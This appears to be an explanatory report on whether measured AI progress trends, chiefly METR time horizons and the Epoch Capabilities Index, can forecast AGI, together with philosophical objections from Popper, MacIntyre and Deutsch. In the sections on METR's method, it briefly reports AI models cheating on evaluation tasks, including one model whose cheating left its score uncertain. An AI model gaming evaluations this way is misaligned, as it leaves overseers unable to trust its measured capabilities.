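# Can measured trends in AI progress foresee breakthroughs toward AGI?

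## What is measured, and what counts as a breakthrough

Forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at or above human level. A common method is trend extrapolation, which involves fitting a curve to measurements of past progress and extending it to future dates. Critics doubt that this can work if AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

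OpenAI's o1, released in an early version on 12 September 2024, shows the difficulty. It was the first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results, and o1 learned to split hard steps into easier ones and to abandon an approach that was failing. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, up from 12% for the earlier model GPT-4o.

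In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison described o1 as an extension of a trick that users had known since 2022, asking a model to think step by step. But nobody could have worked out o1's training method from a chart of earlier scores, because such a chart contains only scores and dates. Forecasters still extend these charts toward AGI, and o1 now appears on them. The best-known chart plots the length of software task a model can complete. On that chart, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes and GPT-5 at 3 hours. Whether these data points justify a forecast depends first on what they measure.

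### Inputs and outputs

Input measures track the computing power, money and algorithmic efficiency that go into developing AI. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each unit of computing power. Forecasters often combine computing power and efficiency into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training compute for leading models at roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and the largest technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year.

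Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and investment among the most robust signals available, but warn that computing power is necessary, not sufficient, for capability. It can also be hard to know which inputs to count. OpenAI found that o1's scores rose with both the computing power used in training and the time the model spent on each answer. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed part of the inputs.

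Output measures record what finished AI systems can do. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring them. For example, MMLU tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps the main record of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A capability index gives each model one score, computed from many benchmarks placed on a common scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks.

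Outputs are closer than inputs to what AGI forecasts try to predict, but they depend heavily on the choice of test. o1 scored 62 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the olympiad qualifier, but only 2.8 points higher on MMLU (90.8% versus 88.0%). A forecaster who saw only the MMLU scores would have had little reason to think anything unusual had happened.

### Saturation

The gain on MMLU was small because there was little room left to improve. When researchers introduced the test in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and the leading models then clustered in the high 80s. This is saturation, the point at which systems score so high on a benchmark that its scores no longer distinguish them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that by August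 2026 the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score, though developers sometimes drop a test because of cost or marketing.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, and older ones did so more often.

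That count is not very reliable. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly a benchmark's size affects its standard error, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same band of the index. The index also rises when the top models all do equally badly on a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a stagnated benchmark can become informative again when a new kind of model arrives, such as reasoning models.

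Saturation makes forecasting harder because it cuts trend lines short. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and the harder test that replaces an old one has its own scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that in 2013 someone could have used a chart of speech-recognition scores to guess the scores for 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Nor can anyone forecast much later systems' scores on benchmarks that do not exist yet. Writing new tests faster only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that building and checking the tasks takes so much time and money that it is hard to produce new tests fast enough to keep up with the models.

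So forecasters began to link tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives two examples of why this is needed. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, o1 and its successor o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A scale that spans both tests can separate all four models. Ho and colleagues build theirs from the scores of models that have taken several of the same benchmarks, whereas METR compares tasks by how long they take people. Both methods produce a trend line covering several years, but they assume that one number can represent a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not strictly true.

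Linked measures also run out of hard tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of those months was real.

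METR's next major update, in November, added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

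### Breakthroughs and jumps

A breakthrough is a new idea or method that makes possible something that refining the old methods did not. A paradigm shift is a breakthrough that replaces the basic way AI systems are built or trained. The line between paradigm shifts and other breakthroughs is not sharp. Akhtar and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a paradigm shift, but someone applying the definition more strictly could object that the new training adds to the older training on text rather than replacing it.

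Both terms describe ideas. A jump, by contrast, is something on a chart: a measurement well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to cover the same distance:

size of jump in years = (observed score − score the trend predicted) ÷ yearly slope of the trend

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes an example of how to measure a jump. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. If a new development takes the quantity to 800, the jump is (800 − 610) ÷ 2, or 95 years of progress at the earlier rate. Where a trend grows by a constant factor, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the scores. If time horizons double every seven months and a new model's horizon is four times the predicted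 one, the model is two doublings, or fourteen months, ahead of the trend.

Whether a result counts as a breakthrough depends on the predicted score, which depends on the curve fitted to past data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship far larger than any other ship of its time. It was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. Noise also makes jumps harder to identify. At one doubling every seven months, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about two years of progress, so a one-year jump could easily go unnoticed, or appear where none had happened.

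A breakthrough need not cause a very large jump in measured progress. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet led much of the field to take up neural networks, yet AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates. That trend consisted of only two years of competition results, so this is thin evidence. Penicillin did not put the fall in US syphilis deaths ten years ahead of trend either. AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years, so these cases don't rule out smaller ones, and in AI even a two-year jump would matter a great deal.

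A new method can also change the rate of progress. The first jet-propelled car to take the land speed record did not advance it by ten years' worth of progress at once, but around that time progress in the record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. A saturated benchmark can't show even a large advance, because no model can score above 100%.

### Three questions in one

People who argue about AI forecasts are often answering different questions, such as which breakthrough will come next, when a measured score will pass a given level, or whether a system at that level would be AGI.

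Sarma and colleagues write that trend extrapolation "cannot predict discontinuities", which they say include both breakthroughs and plateaus. That is true of what the next breakthrough will be, but less clearly true of when models will reach a given capability. Someone in early 2024 could have extended the time-horizon trend to 40 minutes without knowing how models would get there, and the predicted date would have held up as long as new ideas kept arriving at about the usual pace and none caused a large jump. *Measuring AGI*, from the futurist site Transpolitica, however, lists cases in which a single breakthrough sped up a whole field, including quantum mechanics and the steam engine. On that view, AGI could come well before the date a trend implies.

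We can correctly predict when AI will reach a score and still not know what the score means. In its original study of time horizons, from March 2025, METR projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month, provided the results carried over to real software work. The study tested tidy, self-contained technical tasks and provided little evidence about other kinds of work, as Second Thoughts points out. Many readers nevertheless took the projection as a forecast of AGI within five years. A year later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly objected that METR's chart covers software development, "Not general intelligence".

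### How the definition of AGI moves the date

Whether a given score amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and there are many. Sarma and colleagues use one close to this report's, but theirs covers most economically valuable work, not only mental work. Stricter definitions require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another approach draws on intelligence testing and scores systems on ten mental abilities, as a percentage of what a well-educated adult can do. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

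The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. A year earlier, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. The 69-year gap between the two targets in 2023 is about five times the 13 years by which the nearer date moved between the surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

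Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as the technology itself. That can hardly account for all of the 69-year gap, because their summary defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task, and such machines could presumably do every job. (Elsewhere they use a looser wording from an older survey, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical person.) Some of the gap probably reflects how people react to a question's phrasing. The forecasts are also old, since the respondents answered before the first reasoning model existed.

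Forecasting platforms need definitions that a referee can check, and these tend to be easier to meet. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the forecast for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026. The site has used more than one definition. The weaker version requires passing a modest Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person by conversation, along with good marks on a school mathematics exam, 90% on a common-sense test and skill at an old video game. The stronger version requires passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, high scores on programming problems and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. Transpolitica records that in June 2022 the community's forecast was 2028 for the weaker version and 2038 for the stronger one.

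The stronger version also requires an average of 90% on MMLU, a benchmark that has since saturated. The model car task requires robotics, which a definition limited to mental work leaves out. A system could meet either standard for AGI and fail the other.

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI can still disagree about which event counts as its arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its visible effects on the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

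### Four positions

Trend forecasters hold that measured progress has been steady enough, through several changes of method, that extending the trend gives a useful range of dates for AGI. Some critics reply that AGI may need a breakthrough that present trends give no sign of. Others accept the trends but deny that they show how far away AGI is. Naam, for example, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. Still others expect progress to slow as money, chips or data run short, or to speed up as AI takes over AI research. METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that this acceleration was already under way at the company.

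## The case for extending the trend

Trend forecasters argue that they do not need to know what the next breakthrough will be, because scores from the past several years reflect several breakthroughs and many more small improvements. The slope of the trend is the average rate at which all of these together raised the scores. Forecasters who extend the line assume only that new ideas will keep arriving at about the same rate.

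METR's chart of time horizons starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which, according to Second Thoughts, could barely write a coherent paragraph. Since then developers have learned to train models to follow instructions, use software tools and reason at length. Hardly anyone in 2019 could have listed those methods, yet a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits the whole period fairly well.

A simple model shows when this kind of averaging works. Suppose useful ideas arrive at random, three a year on average, and each raises the logarithm of a score by the same amount. Over four years a forecaster should expect twelve ideas, with a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5. The total gain in the logarithm will be within 30% of the forecast about two times in three. Now suppose progress depends instead on large ideas that arrive at random, about once every four years. Over the same period the expected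 number is one, the standard deviation is also one, and there is a 37% chance that no such idea arrives. Extrapolating the trend is therefore sensible only if AI progress comes mostly from many ideas rather than a few.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind METR's chart. It combined two existing sets of longer tasks with 66 new ones that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, so that GPT-2 and the models of 2025 could appear on one scale. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

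METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, as it often does for long tasks. In its January 2026 collection, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

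Next, the AI model attempts each task six times. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated, and then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from 100% toward 0% as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

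AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for an hour. The model also does not have an even chance of success on each one-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

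METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on this chart means a constant doubling time. METR also tried other shapes on the models released up to March 2025. Exponential growth fitted much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes each year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and when the data cover only the lower half of an S, small differences in them produce very different ceilings. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says in a feature in The Indian Express that the staff had not expected such a straight line.

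### The doubling time

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that their doubling time was almost the same at both success rates, 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon was about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so leading models would need another two doublings, or 14 months, to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

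With the larger task collection of January 2026, METR again found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period. On the older tasks, the confidence interval was 162 to 223 days. But for models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024 it was 89 days, though that estimate is based on few models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR concluded that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit since 2023 was 129 days in October 2026, with an interval of 104 to 158.

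The table gives the main values since GPT-4. (Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, managed tasks of about 30 seconds.) The first four rows are METR's January 2026 estimates. The others come from METR's data file as Metavert read it in October, after METR had corrected a fitting error.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
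| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

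METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks, since only 5 of the 228 take a person that long. In June it declined to give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11 hours with those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Newsroom America reports that METR added longer tasks in November and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

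Despite these wide intervals, the slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

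An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the bottom of that easier range, so some of the fast growth measured since 2023 may come from models crossing it.

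### From a trend to a date

Forecasting from the trend requires a target horizon and the number of doublings needed to reach it. The leading horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. A working month is 167 hours, and log₂(167) is 7.4, so reaching a one-month horizon takes 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months, until mid-2029, if each doubling takes seven months, or 30 months, until about September 2027, if each takes four.

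The starting point matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon in March 2025 had been two hours, each date would be one doubling time earlier. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April 2026 leaves 3.3 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the trend reaches the target in June 2027, and at seven months per doubling, in early 2028. The interval around that measurement is 8.5 to 55.1 hours, so the faster date could fall anywhere from November 2026 to October 2027. For 80% reliability, the starting point is the model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and even the faster rate then gives spring 2028.

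Forecasters usually blend the long-run and recent rates. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest horizon a model would have at the end of that year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

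*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, estimates the uncertainty more formally. It fits one trend line from 2019 and another from 2023, leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours, and extends both lines to estimate when they will reach a working day, week, month and year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of the models to get a range of dates. The range covers variation among the models but not error in METR's tasks, and the paper presents the dates as conditional on the trend continuing.

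None of these dates is a forecast of AGI. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours. An experienced employee who knows the project could do much more in that time, so a horizon of 167 hours would not mean that AI can replace an employee for a month. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. To forecast AGI from these trends, a forecaster must also judge which horizon, on which tasks, would be enough.

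### Linking benchmarks through difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of work than METR's trend. Ho and colleagues borrowed the idea from the theory of exams, in which statisticians estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In their version the students are AI models and each benchmark plays the part of a question:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

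C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula therefore predicts WinoGrande scores of 91% and 92%, which hardly separates the models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, they would score 29% and 51%.

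A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the data, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needed scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. An old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common, but they can still be placed on the same scale because models released between them share some benchmarks with each.

Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities without using release dates or computing power. When they plotted these estimates against release date, the leading models fell close to a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The yearly rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because nothing in the method favours steady growth, this is better evidence for a smooth trend than a curve chosen because it fits.

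Extending the line from late 2025 gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. To estimate what such a model could do, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and derived a conversion, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. They project a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year. METR's trend gives a similar figure for that date if horizons double every four months, but only about 70 hours if they double every seven. The match with the faster rate supports the projection less than it seems to, because the conversion comes from METR's data. Ho and colleagues call their projection naive and warn that it does not account for what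 drives the trend.

The published index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The highest-scoring model in Epoch's series, Claude Fable 5, reached 162 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. A forecaster who started from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 and added 6 points a year would have expected about 146 for June 2026. So averaging over past breakthroughs protects a forecaster only if the period is long enough to include breakthroughs as important as the ones to come.

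### Why progress might stay smooth

A past trend is a weak reason to expect more of the same unless something sustains it. Forecasters argue that small improvements sustain this one by adding up. A long task consists of many steps, and a model that gets stuck on one of them usually fails the task. If it fails each step with a small probability p, it will complete half of all tasks that are about 0.69 ÷ p steps long. To double that length, developers have to halve p. If this account is right, METR's trend means that the failure rate per step has halved about every seven months, and anything that fixes a common mistake or adds practice on one kind of step helps to lower it. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to such gains in reliability and error recovery, along with better reasoning and tool use.

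Inputs have also grown steadily. If each tenfold increase in an input multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and the input grows by a constant percentage each year, then the horizon will grow exponentially. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, in the middle of the range in the RAND report. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Together these rates imply that a tenfold increase in compute has accompanied a horizon about 5.5 times as long. This calculation includes the effects of everything that improved alongside compute, such as algorithms and training data, so it does not show that compute alone would sustain the trend. Forecasters still have reason to watch the inputs, because a trend that depends on them should change when their growth rate does.

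Computer chips are the standard precedent. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year, and predicted that this would continue. Exponential growth lasted for more than fifty years, while engineers replaced one way of making chips with another. A plausible explanation is Wright's law, the observation that the cost of many products falls by a similar percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Chip production grew exponentially, so costs fell at a steady rate. But the doubling time changed. The best-known version of Moore's law puts it at two years, and a forecaster who kept assuming one year would have been badly wrong within a decade.

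The airspeed record shows the same pattern with more visible breaks. Three or four generations of aircraft engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, each improved until it neared its physical limits, and then a new kind of engine took over. A chart of the record shows one long climb, but an expert on propellers would have foreseen only the first part. The climb stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Chips and airspeed show that successive breakthroughs can form one trend, but not how often they do, because both examples are famous partly for how long their trends lasted.

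### Knowing that a trend must end

Critics of AI forecasts often say that every exponential turns out to be a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that AI progress will level off at some point, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen, and so have no reason to think it will happen before AI reaches some particular level.

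Alexander collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it did not. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling. Energy forecasters expected solar power's growth to level off, and revised their predictions year after year as it continued. He also cites a Wharton team's model that predicted a plateau in METR's time horizons shortly before a newly released AI system exceeded it. These examples are hand-picked, and someone could similarly list trends that forecasters extended too far, as Alexander acknowledges. But his argument requires only that people who know a trend must end are often wrong about when.

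He says the best way to find the date is to understand the process. Epidemiologists can estimate when an outbreak will peak from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. An engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets would reach their limit. In AI, forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres, much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of data, and very little about why larger models work better.

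Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for anyone who considers the process a complete mystery. The law holds that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He reasons that a random moment is unlikely to fall right at the end of a process. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor is very unlikely to arrive within an hour of the next eruption, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of T ÷ (T + t) of lasting at least t more years.

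Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so T was seven years when he wrote. The median forecast is then that the trend will last another seven years, and the chance that it breaks within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The same formula gives an 84% chance that it lasts until September 2027 and about a 70% chance that it lasts until mid-2029, the two dates on which METR's trend reaches a working month. Alexander argues that anyone who expects the trend to stop sooner should either offer a model of AI progress and explain what is wrong with the existing ones, or say why Lindy's law is the wrong default.

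The rule gives the chance that a trend changes but not the direction of the change, so progress could just as well speed up as slow down. The result also depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend, and Alexander calls his choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. Someone who thinks that reasoning models began a new trend in September 2024 would set T at about 20 months, and the chance of that trend lasting until mid-2029 would fall to about 35%.

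## The objection that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

Trend forecasters count on new ideas continuing to arrive, but some philosophers object that nobody can predict a new idea, because predicting it would mean already having it. A more practical objection is that even inventors have badly misjudged how close they were to a breakthrough. Forecasters reply that they can estimate how often breakthroughs arrive without knowing what the next one will be.

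### Predicting the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against Marxists and others who believed they had found laws of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that predicting history was a poor method. He later came to believe that such prediction was impossible "for strictly logical reasons".

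Mises Wire calls the claim about the growth of knowledge the key step. Alasdair MacIntyre defends it in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub. He then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

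MacIntyre applies this only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could write about flying machines because anyone who knows about birds and machines can put the two together. Many advances in AI also combine known ideas. For instance, o1 combined step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning, neither of which was new. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written soon after o1's release, describes rumours of the new training approach that had circulated for a long time under code names such as "Strawberry". A well-informed outsider could have guessed roughly what was coming, though probably not how well it would work.

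MacIntyre also argues from mathematical logic. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's proof rules out only a procedure that is right about every statement. MacIntyre's program would need to identify only some of the provable ones, and it could do that, or be right nine times out of ten, without contradicting Church.

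### From the idea to the date

Applied to AGI, the argument about the wheel runs as follows:

1. To predict a radically new idea, a forecaster must be able to state it.
2. Anyone who can state the idea already has it, so nobody can predict it in advance.
3. AGI depends on at least one radically new idea.
4. Therefore nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they concern what the idea is rather than when it will come. The editor of a mathematics journal cannot state next year's theorems, but can be almost certain that there will be some and can estimate how many from past years' numbers. Similarly, the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that someone would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. Trend forecasters make the same kind of prediction when they give a date for AI to reach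 a particular score or time horizon.

Popper allowed that some kinds of social prediction are compatible with his argument. MacIntyre comes closer to the forecasters' position, accepting that researchers can explain why discoveries are more frequent in some periods than in others. He mentions work on this that goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. He also cites a 1975 study by Smyth and Ash, which found that economic forecasts for the OECD had done worse than simple rules, such as assuming that growth would match its average over the past ten years. MacIntyre meant this as a criticism of economists, but it also gives mild support to extending trends.

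The objection's other weak point is its premise that AGI needs a radically new idea. If combining and scaling up existing methods can produce AGI, the example of the wheel does not apply.

### Deutsch's missing idea

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues for that premise directly. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he says that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, but that the field has made no progress in sixty years. In his view, researchers treat a mind as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, whereas people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, which nobody knows how to program. He concludes that the problem belongs to philosophy rather than computer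 science, and that perhaps only a single idea is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

Deutsch expects the answer to be fairly simple. He says that humans have this ability and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is a weak reason to expect a single idea, because those differences amount to tens of millions of letters and work only together with everything the two species share, which nobody knows how to program either.

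Deutsch's definition of AGI is also much stricter than the ability to do most economically valuable mental work. It requires every mental ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". By this definition, METR's time horizons could keep doubling without bringing AGI any closer.

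Deutsch's position is much harder to defend if AGI is defined by economic value. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AI systems that have moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks and produced a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Deutsch would probably answer that people chose those problems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would find it convincing if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it found the answer. A model either passes such a test or fails it, so the results would give forecasters no trend to extend.

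### Can anyone give odds?

Deutsch goes further than the argument about the wheel and also rejects putting odds on breakthroughs. In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet, such as that people will solve a problem "within X years". In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted on the blog noah's notes, he says that even "the probability of an outcome" can't be predicted when new knowledge will significantly affect the outcome.

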